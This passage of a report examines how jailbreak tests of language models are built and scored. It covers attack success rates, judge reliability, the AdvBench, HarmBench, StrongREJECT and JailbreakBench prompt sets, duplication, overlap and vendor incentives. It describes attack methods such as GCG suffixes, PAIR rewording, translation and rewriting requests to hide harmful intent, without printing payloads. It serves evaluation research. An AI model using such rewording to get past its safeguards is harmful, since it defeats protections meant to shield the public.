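# Prompt sets in vendor jailbreak tests: selection, duplication, contamination and selective reporting

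## How a jailbreak test works and where the prompts enter

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud, malicious code or harassment. A jailbreak is a way of wording or setting up a request so that a model answers when it would otherwise refuse, and a jailbreak test measures how often such attempts succeed. Both academic groups and vendors run these tests. In this report, vendors are companies that sell AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), guardrails (separate filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs) or related security products.

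The result of a jailbreak test is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attempts, or of harmful requests, that count as a success for the attacker. The ASR depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model, so a different set of requests can give a very different percentage for the same model.

### From request to percentage

A test begins with a base prompt, which is a harmful request stated plainly. The prompt set is the collection of these base prompts or, in some tests, of ready-made attack prompts. The attack rewrites the base prompt into something that the target (the model or system under test) is more likely to answer, for example by translating it, setting it inside a story or adding text to it. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, decides whether the target's response counts as a success, and the tester averages the verdicts.

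Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the base prompt as P, the attack as a transformation τ, the target as L and the judge as J, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For n base prompts with one response each:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ), with i running from 1 to n

The base prompt appears twice inside the sum. The tester builds the attack from it, and the judge checks the response against it to decide whether the target did what the original request asked. The prompts enter a third time when the tester averages over the whole set. Some testers divide by attempts instead of prompts, and some count a prompt as a success if any one of many attempts gets through, which raises the rate.

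The transformation τ can also leave the base prompts unaltered. This gives a baseline, without which it is hard to know what the attack contributed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a public prompt set. According to a language-model judge, one of the targets, Vicuna-7B, answered 24% of the requests with no attack and 34% under each of two of the more elaborate attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, measures the target with and without attacks, using identical judges, and reports the difference as its headline figure.

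Changing the judge can move the success rate even further. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword rule that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Purpose-built judges also give conflicting results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used ones, which do not share a definition of success.

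### Ten invented prompts

Suppose the attack, the target and the judge stay fixed. One tester writes ten base prompts (Set A), gets one response to each and records the verdicts. A second tester replaces three of the prompts with new ones (Set B). The topics and verdicts in this example are invented.

| | Set A: topic | Verdict | Set B: topic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing email | 1 | Phishing email | 1 |
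| 2 | Nerve agent | 0 | **Fake product reviews** | 1 |
| 3 | Abuse of a religious group | 0 | Abuse of a religious group | 0 |
| 4 | Tax evasion | 1 | Tax evasion | 1 |
| 5 | Pipe bomb | 0 | **Obscene song lyrics** | 1 |
| 6 | Tracking an ex-partner | 0 | Tracking an ex-partner | 0 |
| 7 | Plagiarised essay | 1 | Plagiarised essay | 1 |
| 8 | Forged passport | 0 | **Drug doses without a doctor** | 1 |
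| 9 | Stolen credit cards | 0 | Stolen credit cards | 0 |
| 10 | Election rumour | 1 | Election rumour | 1 |
| | **ASR** | **4/10 = 40%** | **ASR** | **7/10 = 70%** |

A reader who saw only the two percentages might conclude that somebody had weakened the model. Replacing three of the four successful prompts in Set A with more weapons requests that the target refuses would instead lower the rate to 10%. Swapping k prompts out of n can move the rate by as much as k/n in either direction.

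Real targets vary this much by topic. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that in testing at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, reported a similar spread in a test by Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. Pooled across 15 models, success rates ranged from 3.70% for prompts about bomb threats (2 of 54 attacks) to 61.33% for prompts about murder (46 of 75).

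### What the rate is an estimate of

No one can tell whether 40% or 70% is the better figure until the tester says what the ten prompts are supposed to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft start from this point and borrow their framework from statistics and the social sciences.

They compare a jailbreak test to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, and 40% on the standard one. Those rates describe the people in the trial, and doctors use them as evidence about a wider population of patients. In a jailbreak test, that population corresponds to a distribution of attacker goals, meaning all the harmful things people might ask for, each with some weight. The prompt set is the sample that stands in for this distribution, and the ASR estimates how often attacks would succeed across it.

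Formally, a tester should specify a threat model with three parts: a success criterion s, a goal distribution 𝒟, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can afford. For one response per prompt, the quantity of interest is then

α = the probability that s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1, for a base prompt P drawn at random from 𝒟

The tester has no direct access to s or 𝒟, so the judge J substitutes for the ideal criterion s and the prompt set for 𝒟. 𝒟 does not have to reflect real traffic. It could be, for example, the range of requests that a company's usage policy forbids, as long as the tester says so and picks prompts to match.

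Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that are jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities would be worth comparing even if measured perfectly. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients enrol. So does comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-392 rate, as they found a published study had done. Prompts can cause the same failure. Testers often report a higher ASR for one topic than for another and infer that the model is weaker there, though nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the two groups of prompts, and one group may be much harder than the other. If both groups were samples of what people actually send to a deployed system, the comparison would be meaningful as a measure of failures in ordinary use.

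The second condition, measurement validity, requires each ASR to measure its own α accurately. A badly matched prompt set violates this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier evaluation by Junjie Chu and others, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts with no attack, and over 80% in some categories. One prompt in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* do something rather than asking it to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% in this category as a failure to enforce the policy, but such prompts cannot support that conclusion.

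An unreliable judge breaks validity in a way that is easier to write down. If the judge catches a share TPR of the real successes, and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, then on average

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, two targets both have a true α of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the ASRs are 60% and 46%. This would happen if the judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first target, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second. Using the same judge for every target is therefore not enough to make their ASRs comparable.

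### Rates, rankings and demonstrations

Vendors publish three sorts of result, and the prompt set plays a different part in each.

The simplest jailbreak test measures the attack success rate (ASR) over a set of prompts. Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models and got ASRs from 2.19% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 64.91% (Amazon's Nova Micro). In a separate set of multi-turn attacks, where the attacker adapts over a conversation, ASRs ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Cisco's team assembled the prompts to balance breadth with "high-ASR adversarial prompts", and Conley and Chang warn against reading the results as estimates of real-world prevalence. The warning is sensible, but it is still unclear which distribution of goals the 2,006 prompts represent.

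A ranking puts models in order, often by a composite score. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley describe Cisco's ranking as giving equal weight to resistance against single prompts and against multi-turn attacks. With the figures in *Proprietary Problems*, this weighting would put GPT-5.4 (about 86 out of 100) ahead of Nova 2 Lite (about 79), although Nova 2 Lite resisted multi-turn attacks much better.

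The security company F5 objects to plain ASR because it treats every attack as equal. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* describes a score that also reflects an attack's impact and the effort it takes. The prompt library it describes grows by more than 10,000 attack prompts a month, which keeps the test current but makes scores harder to compare over time. In F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the July edition of the ranking, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.62 to 89.67 in a month. F5 had also added a new attack to its suite during that month, so the two scores alone do not show how much of the drop is due to the model.

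Models in the same table may have faced different tests. 0DIN's *LLM Rankings*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, at one point listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 18% (309 of 1,683 probes), just above GPT-5 mini at 17% (278 of 1,598). If the larger set contains all of the smaller one, 32 successes among the 85 extra probes would account for the order. Some rankings use a different measure instead of the share of prompts that succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research institute FAR.AI, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of its four models were jailbroken for under $300 each.

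A demonstration reports one jailbreak that worked. Security Boulevard reported in August 2025 that two startups, SPLX and NeuralTrust, had jailbroken GPT-5 a day after its release. Sestito (2025), in *Universal Bypass Discovery*, announced that the vendor HiddenLayer had a single technique that worked on nearly all major models. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", and it can be a sound one, because a single success refutes the claim that a safeguard is unbeatable. But a demonstration doesn't report every attempt, so readers can't tell how often the technique fails or on which requests.

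The difference had large consequences in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify some known software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls that took the model offline for everyone, and lifted them after 18 days. Anthropic called the finding a narrow, non-universal jailbreak and said other models had the same capability. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic now wants a shared industry standard for rating jailbreaks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

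### Who gains from a high number

Vendors that publish worrying results usually sell the remedy. In its post on the 15-model test, Cisco argues that if no model is safe under repeated attack, protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails, monitoring and red-teaming. It also says the findings inform its product Cisco AI Defense. Cisco had run an earlier test of open-weight models with that product's assessment tool, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). F5 ends its introduction to the CASI ranking by offering F5 AI Red Team. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, promotes the parent company's products after presenting its guardrail test results.

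A company that sells guardrails benefits from a high attack success rate (ASR) on unprotected models and a low one when it tests its own filter. Its choice of prompts can shift the ASR in its favor even when every verdict is correct. Its choice of configuration can do the same. Cisco tests models without added guardrails, which gives a common baseline but also shows the models in the state where a guardrail looks most necessary.

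These tests are still useful to buyers because a vendor can run many competing models on the same prompts under the same conditions, which most customers couldn't do themselves. Developers can use the results to find weak spots to fix. In the Cisco test, the most effective prompt template succeeded 37.50% of the time. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the attack success rate on any of the worst templates or topics rises by more than three points.

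Comparisons are most trustworthy when almost nothing varies between the tests. Conley and Chang tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and then on, and the multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. Both tests used the same prompt banks and procedure, so the result helps a customer choose between the two settings, even if different prompts would have made the gap wider or narrower.

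## The public prompt sets and how they were made

Jailbreak testers can download base prompts instead of writing them. Researchers usually use four public sets: AdvBench, released in 2023, and HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, released within about two months of one another in early 2024. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 papers had cited these sets and their close relatives. Their creators tested them on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now long out of date, but researchers still use the prompts.

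### AdvBench: a test set for one attack

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) needed a way to test Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack they introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply when added after a harmful request. Existing benchmarks tested whether altered text could fool a model at tasks such as judging sentiment, so they could not measure whether a model would produce harmful content.

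AdvBench consists of two lists. One holds 500 "harmful strings", short pieces of text that the attacker must get the model to output exactly. The other holds 500 "harmful behaviours", which are instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. Later studies take their base prompts from the behaviours.

A language model wrote most of the prompts. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 behaviours by hand, showed five of them, chosen at random, to the open-weight model Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, and asked it for ten more. They repeated this with new samples. The method is quick, but many of the requests it produces are nearly the same.

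The themes include threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime, with no formal categories. Zou and colleagues wanted requests that models at the time refused, and did not try to settle what a model ought to refuse. With no attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests they tried and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

AdvBench has no official split between prompts for developing an attack and prompts for testing it. In their experiments, Zou and colleagues tuned the attack on 25 behaviours, tested it on 100 held-out ones, and used 388 to see whether it worked on other models. AdvBench also had no purpose-built judge, and a human sometimes had to decide what counted as a reasonable attempt. The keyword rule that Nguyen and colleagues tested comes from Zou and colleagues' work.

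### Three replacements

By early 2024, jailbreak papers were hard to compare. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, most of them with fewer than 100 distinct requests. Even the maximum response length could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when a keyword rule was used to score responses.

HarmBench was meant to be a common standard. Its authors, including Zou and Wang from the AdvBench team, had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them then wrote the requests by hand, using the summary as a guide. They dropped or changed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. The final set has seven topic categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment,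 other illegal activities, and general harm.

HarmBench also groups its 510 requests by form. The 200 "standard" requests are self-contained instructions like those in AdvBench. Another 100 are "contextual", meaning they come with a passage of background text, and 100 ask for copyrighted books or lyrics. The remaining 110 include an image. HarmBench includes contextual requests because a model does little extra harm by repeating what a search engine would find. One author spent ten minutes on Google looking for answers to requests sampled from several sets, 20 from each. They found answers for half of the AdvBench sample and none of HarmBench's contextual requests.

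Unlike AdvBench, HarmBench is officially split into 100 requests for development (the "validation" set) and 410 for testing. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test requests or on anything with the same meaning. They supply a separate judge for each part, so that a developer who optimises against the validation judge is still scored by a different one. The test judge is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for the task, and it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. For copyright requests, a program checks whether the output matches the protected text.

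StrongREJECT came out in the same month, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* in response to attacks that had high reported success rates but produced useless answers. When they tried to reproduce one that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, GPT-4 gave them vague or incoherent text. Their set has 313 prompts, with at least 50 in each of six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content.

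Some of the prompts are new, written by hand or with the help of language models, and the rest come from seven earlier sources. To choose among the older prompts, Souly and colleagues:

1. removed topics that models almost always answer, such as lobbying;
2. removed near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of the prompts' meaning;
3. discarded any prompt that at least one of nine current models answered;
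4. sorted the remainder into the six categories with GPT-3.5;
5. read through what was left and rejected anything vague or unanswerable.

The third step keeps the baseline low, so a tester can credit most successes to the attack. It also makes the set depend on what models happened to refuse in 2024.

For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues took the opposite approach to the HarmBench team and kept only prompts that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Responses to these prompts are easier to check, and researchers can publish them without revealing anything dangerous. A high success rate on StrongREJECT is therefore evidence that a model's refusals fail, but little evidence that the model offers an attacker more than a web search would.

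The StrongREJECT judge gives a graded score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the response's specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the judge rescales both ratings to a 0 to 1 scale. A response rated 3 for specificity and 5 for persuasiveness would score (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. HarmBench's judge gives only a yes or no, and counts any clear attempt as a success, even one with errors in its code, for example. The same response can therefore be a full success on HarmBench and a partial one on StrongREJECT.

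*JailbreakBench*, the last of the four, deals mainly with reproducibility. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained that many researchers kept their attack prompts private and calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways, so they set up a leaderboard and a public archive of attack prompts with the responses and verdicts. The base set is deliberately small, with ten prompts in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Some of these categories, such as government decision-making, were rare in earlier sets.

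Each harmful prompt also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so testers can see whether a model or guardrail is refusing everything. With no added defence, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless prompts and Vicuna refused 9%. The prompts are not split into development and test sets. To limit overfitting, Chao and colleagues instead bar people from using the official judge, a Llama 3 70B model with written instructions, while developing attacks to submit.

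That judge agreed with human experts on 90.7% of 300 examples, while HarmBench's judge agreed on only 78.3%, partly because it flagged many harmless responses. But the HarmBench judge came first in the HarmBench team's own comparison, and the StrongREJECT judge had the smallest average error in the StrongREJECT team's. A tester can't pick the best of the three from these results, because each team chose the examples for the comparison its own judge won.

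### Which count is right

Papers that use these sets often disagree about their size. Most of the numbers are correct for some part or version of the set.

| Set | Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 | Behaviours, according to the original paper |
| | 520 | Behaviours in the set that later researchers use |
| | 58 | Distinct behaviours, by the HarmBench team's count |
| | 50 | A popular subset without near-duplicates |
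| HarmBench | 510 | All requests |
| | 400 | Text requests (no images) |
| | 300 | Text requests without the copyright ones |
| | 200 | Standard requests |
| | 80 | Text requests in the development set |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Harmful prompts (200 with the harmless ones) |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | All prompts |

AdvBench contains 520 behaviours, although Zou and colleagues gave the number as 500. Souly and colleagues counted 520 when they filtered the set in 2024, and Golchin and Wetter counted the same number in 2026. The groups of 25, 100 and 388 behaviours in the original experiments add up to 513 if they don't overlap, which also suggests a total above 500. *LJ-Bench* (2026) correctly gives 520 but credits the set to Chen and others in 2022, who had published an unrelated benchmark with the same name.

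Papers use the name HarmBench for several subsets of its prompts as well as for the full set. *TwinBreak* (2025) describes it as a set of 200 prompts, *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) as 300, and *Strong but Brittle* (2025) as 400. The choice of subset can change the score a great deal, so a HarmBench score means little unless the report names the subset. In the HarmBench team's tests with no attack, Vicuna-7B complied with 21.5% of the standard requests and 52.0% of the contextual ones. Across all 400 text requests the figure was 24.3%, because the model rarely reproduced copyrighted text.

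### What researchers use in 2026

The newer sets have not displaced AdvBench. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), from November, calls the 50-prompt subset the most common benchmark in earlier research on black-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker sees only the model's responses. The study uses that subset for its main results and HarmBench's 80 development prompts as a second test. Other studies combine parts of different sets. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, took their prompts from AdvBench and their scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, but ran those instructions on a different judge model. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a study of a jailbreak defence, mainly uses JailbreakBench, including all 100 harmful prompts and 582 attack prompts from the archive. Among AI companies, Google was an early user of JailbreakBench, for its Gemini 1.5 model in 2024.

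Two of the four teams expected to revise their prompts. Zou and colleagues wrote that AdvBench might need adjusting as developers changed what their models prohibit. Chao and colleagues planned periodic updates to JailbreakBench, possibly with more prompts and a new judge. Studies from 2026 still use AdvBench with 520 behaviours and JailbreakBench with 100.

Some of those prompts may be out of date. In experiments for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), older models answered a considerable share of the JailbreakBench prompts without any attack, and newer models answered some. One possible explanation in the study is that current safety policies no longer forbid everything on the list. If so, a tester who counts every answer as a failure is applying rules that the model's developer has dropped.

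### Prompts in more than one set

Of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from a source it labels "TDC/HarmBench", and 55 are original. TDC is the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition whose prompts the HarmBench team later added to its own set. *TwinBreak* swaps the original and reused totals, reporting 45 original prompts and 55 from HarmBench.

AdvBench supplied 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts (8%). Another 35 came from a collection of questions that Shen and others used to test "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, and 32 came from five smaller sources. The remaining 221 are new. None came from HarmBench, which appeared at almost the same time.

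How much HarmBench drew on AdvBench is harder to quantify. Mazeika and colleagues say they modelled the 200 standard requests on AdvBench and the TDC set, which could mean anything from a shared format to close paraphrase.

The judges share sources too. To choose the JailbreakBench judge, Chao and colleagues used 200 responses to jailbreaks of AdvBench requests, plus 100 harmless examples. Souly and colleagues trained a small version of the StrongREJECT judge, which researchers can run themselves, on 15,000 responses, about 11,000 of them from HarmBench. One of the two datasets in a newer paper, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, starts with 260 questions from JailbreakBench and another set, JailbreakRadar, so AdvBench prompts may now influence which judges researchers trust.

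### Why agreement between the sets is weak evidence

Researchers often repeat an experiment on a second set to show that the result doesn't depend on the first. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) relies mostly on AdvBench and uses JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct to test whether the effects hold beyond it. *Strong but Brittle* counts AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT among "5 distinct jailbreak benchmarks". Agreement across several sets rules out some flukes, such as a result that depends on a few odd prompts in one set, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between sets with nothing in common.

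Part of the agreement is arithmetic. The ASR on JailbreakBench is a weighted average of the rates on its three sources:

ASR = 0.18 × (AdvBench prompts) + 0.27 × (TDC/HarmBench prompts) + 0.55 × (original prompts)

Chao and colleagues published the separate rates. When they used PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request to another, Vicuna complied with 83% of the AdvBench prompts, 81% of the TDC/HarmBench prompts and 58% of the original prompts. The formula gives 69%, the rate they reported for the whole set. A researcher checking a result from AdvBench would want the 58% rate for the original prompts.

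The gap is sometimes smaller, and on GPT-4 the same attack did slightly better on the original prompts (31%) than on those from AdvBench (28%). Chao and colleagues consider the rates fairly consistent across sources and attribute the differences to the mix of topics. Chance also plays a part, since there are only 18 AdvBench prompts and a single verdict moves their rate by more than five points. Still, on all four models they tested, their strongest attack had a lower success rate on the original prompts than on either borrowed group.

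Shared prompts explain much less of the result on StrongREJECT. Golchin and Wetter used AdvBench and HarmBench to develop a method of rewording requests, then tried it on StrongREJECT to see whether it worked elsewhere. The average success rate across models rose from 3.54% to 88.06%, much as it had on AdvBench. The 25 prompts that StrongREJECT shares with AdvBench could account for at most eight percentage points of that rise.

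A more likely reason for the similar results is that the sets resemble each other even where they share no prompts. All three teams in 2024 worked from AI companies' usage policies, and all three used OpenAI's. Most of the prompts are short, direct requests in English that make the harmful purpose plain. If models handle that kind of request unusually well or unusually badly, the results from every set will be misleading in the same way.

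A second prompt set is a better check when its prompts take a different form from the first set's. By that standard, HarmBench's 80 development prompts complement AdvBench better than JailbreakBench does, because half are contextual or copyright requests, which AdvBench lacks.

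## Duplicates, unanswerable requests and overt wording in the public sets

Many of AdvBench's 520 behaviours are near-duplicates that ask for essentially the same thing in almost the same words. Critics have also found prompts in the public sets that ask for something a language model can't provide, or something its developer permits. They also complain that most prompts state their harmful purpose more openly than a real attacker would. Some of these defects raise the attack success rate (ASR) and others lower it.

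### Near-duplicates

Souly and colleagues counted 24 AdvBench prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions, nearly 5% of the set. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), a study of how easily further training removes a model's refusals, also reports 24 AdvBench prompts that contain the word "bomb", and seven among the 783 in its own set. Chao and colleagues wrote that AdvBench had "several dozen" such requests, which overstates the count. The repetition is probably a side effect of having a language model write most of the prompts from a few samples.

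A keyword search finds only one cluster of repeats. To measure duplication across a whole set, Golchin and Wetter compared every prompt with every other:

1. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each pair of prompts, they calculated the cosine similarity of the embeddings.
3. They chose a threshold and called a prompt unique if its similarity to every other prompt fell below it. The remaining prompts counted as duplicates.
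4. They repeated this with random samples of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, taking as many problems as the safety set had prompts.

For two embeddings a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the prompts have little in common. Researchers have no agreed threshold for "too similar", so the maths problems serve as a basis for comparison.

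| Set | Prompts | Unique at 0.85 | Threshold needed for 85% unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | about 11% | 0.99 |
| GSM8K sample | 520 | nearly 94% | 0.85 |
| HarmBench (standard) | 200 | 84% | 0.9 |
| GSM8K sample | 200 | 96.5% | 0.8 |

Even at a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts have a near-identical partner. At 0.99, where the matches are almost exact copies, over 11% do. About 57 prompts (11%) are unique at 0.85, but AdvBench has more than 57 different requests because each group of duplicates adds at least one.

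GSM8K may be a stricter yardstick than Golchin and Wetter suggest. They call it lenient because nobody expects maths problems to be as varied as attacks, but each maths problem has its own names, objects and numbers, while an AdvBench prompt is a single sentence that often opens with the same few words as others in the set. Their embedding model should reduce the effect of shared openings, but HarmBench is still the better comparison. Its standard prompts are also short instructions on harmful topics, and 84% of them are unique at a threshold where only 11% of AdvBench's are. HarmBench is smaller, so each prompt has fewer chances of a match, but size explains little of the gap. Going from 200 maths problems to 520 lowered the unique share by only about three percentage points.

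### What the merge removed

For their tests on models, Golchin and Wetter kept one random prompt from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. Golchin (2026) writes in *The AI safety illusion*, a blog post about the study, that over 70% of AdvBench prompts have a match at that threshold. If the true share is close to 70%, about 156 prompts have no match and the other 364 form about 51 groups, averaging seven prompts each.

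All 200 HarmBench prompts survived the same merge, and Golchin and Wetter don't explain why. This looks odd because 16% of the prompts are duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.85, and the set needs a threshold of 0.9 to become 85% unique, so it seems that up to 30 duplicates could remain. The figure of 200 isn't a mistake, since each model's ASR on HarmBench is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be with 200 prompts. Probably no two HarmBench prompts reach a similarity of 0.9. In that case, the matches for the 32 or so duplicates all score between 0.85 and 0.9, and 0.9 was just the next threshold the researchers tried.

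Those 32 prompts stayed in the test, even though some would ordinarily count as duplicates. Golchin and Wetter illustrate duplication with a group of requests about chop shops (garages that break up stolen cars), a topic from HarmBench, but their own merge did not combine these requests. A threshold of 0.9 therefore misses some repeats, which may also be why they found 207 distinct requests in AdvBench while the HarmBench team counted 58.

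Duplicates affect the ASR because each copy counts separately. Bomb-making accounts for 4.6% of the score on the full AdvBench, but would account for 0.5% if its 24 requests were merged into one. Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates make models look safer than they are. They do if a model refuses the repeated requests more often than the others. But an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, which makes the model look less safe.

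Duplicates could have a large effect on ASR. If an attack worked on every prompt that has a match and on no others, its ASR would be 70% on the full set and 25% on the merged one, using the estimate of 51 groups. If it worked only on the prompts without a match, the figures would be 30% and 75%. Real results will be less extreme, but this study can't show by how much because Golchin and Wetter tested models only on the merged set. Duplicates also make a result look more precise than it is, because 24 versions of one question are not 24 independent trials.

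### Requests with no good answer, and requests that need no jailbreak

One AdvBench prompt asks for a music video that promotes gun violence. Chao and colleagues give it as an example of an impossible request, since a language model that produces only text can't make a video. They limited JailbreakBench to requests for text.

Souly and colleagues found similar problems in several earlier sets while building StrongREJECT. An AdvBench prompt about eco-terrorism assumes that eco-terrorists want to damage the environment, so it is hard to say what a correct answer would contain. In Shen and others' "Do Anything Now" collection, one question asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Language models wrote both prompts. The hand-written MasterKey set also includes an unanswerable request, for classified information about nuclear weapons, which should not be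 in a model's training data.

Other prompts are too easy. MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 model-written prompts, includes a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places. GPT-4 answers it readily. Another prompt from the earlier sets asks whether a lease agreement is fair.

These are examples, and neither team reports how many such prompts there are. StrongREJECT's filter kept 92 of 1,311 prompts from seven sources (7%), including 25 of the 520 from AdvBench (just under 5%). The filter also removed prompts for reasons other than defects, such as having answers that would be dangerous to publish, so the rejected AdvBench prompts aren't necessarily all defective.

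The effect of an impossible request on the ASR depends on the judge. A model might respond to the music-video prompt with a script or some lyrics. A keyword rule would count this as a success, while a judge that compares the response with the request could reasonably count it as a failure. With the stricter judge, if 5% of the prompts are impossible, no attack can score above 95%, and even a model with no safety training will appear to resist 5% of attacks.

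A keyword rule can overstate jailbreak success even when the prompts are answerable. Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 responses to jailbreak attempts on 60 StrongREJECT prompts and had five people rate each from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). On average, the keyword rule scored responses 0.48 higher than the human raters did, while the HarmBench judge and the main StrongREJECT judge each scored them about 0.01 higher. Every prompt had passed a check that a person could answer it, so a keyword rule would presumably do no better on a set with impossible requests.

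A jailbreak can also make a model handle an answerable request badly. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so the jailbreaks could change only the quality of its answers. Those that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also tended to make GPT-4o get more questions wrong on a general-knowledge test.

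Testers could screen their base prompts with a model like Dolphin. If a capable model that never refuses can't give a useful answer to a prompt, another model's failure to answer it is no evidence of safety.

### Overt wording

Golchin and Wetter mainly criticize the wording of the prompts. They looked at the most common words and short phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found many that make bad intentions obvious, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". They call these "triggering cues" and argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write like this. The argument is plausible, but they support it with general literature on security and adversarial attacks, not with records of what malicious users type.

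To find out how much the wording matters, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request so that it implied the harmful goal without stating it. They sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4o. A rewritten request counted as a success if a judge, also GPT-5.1, rated the response both unsafe and practical enough to use in the real world.

| Set | Prompts | Mean ASR, original | Range across models | Mean ASR, rewritten | Range across models |
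|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 0.00–17.87% | 87.54% | 79.71–95.65% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 0.50–36.00% | 79.10% | 70.50–89.00% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 0.00–20.49% | 88.06% | 73.96–96.53% |

The attack success rate rose by at least 44 percentage points for every model on every set, with the smallest rise for Grok 4 on HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter left out the 25 StrongREJECT prompts that come from AdvBench, so overlap between those two sets did not affect the StrongREJECT result.

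In February 2026, Golchin reported averages for the original prompts of about 5% on AdvBench and 14% on HarmBench, somewhat higher than those in the table. The first seven models in the study's later results have exactly those averages, so the difference comes from the three models that the researchers added afterwards (GLM 5.1, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which refused nearly all the original prompts. The averages for the rewritten prompts barely changed.

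### Whether the rewritten request is the same request

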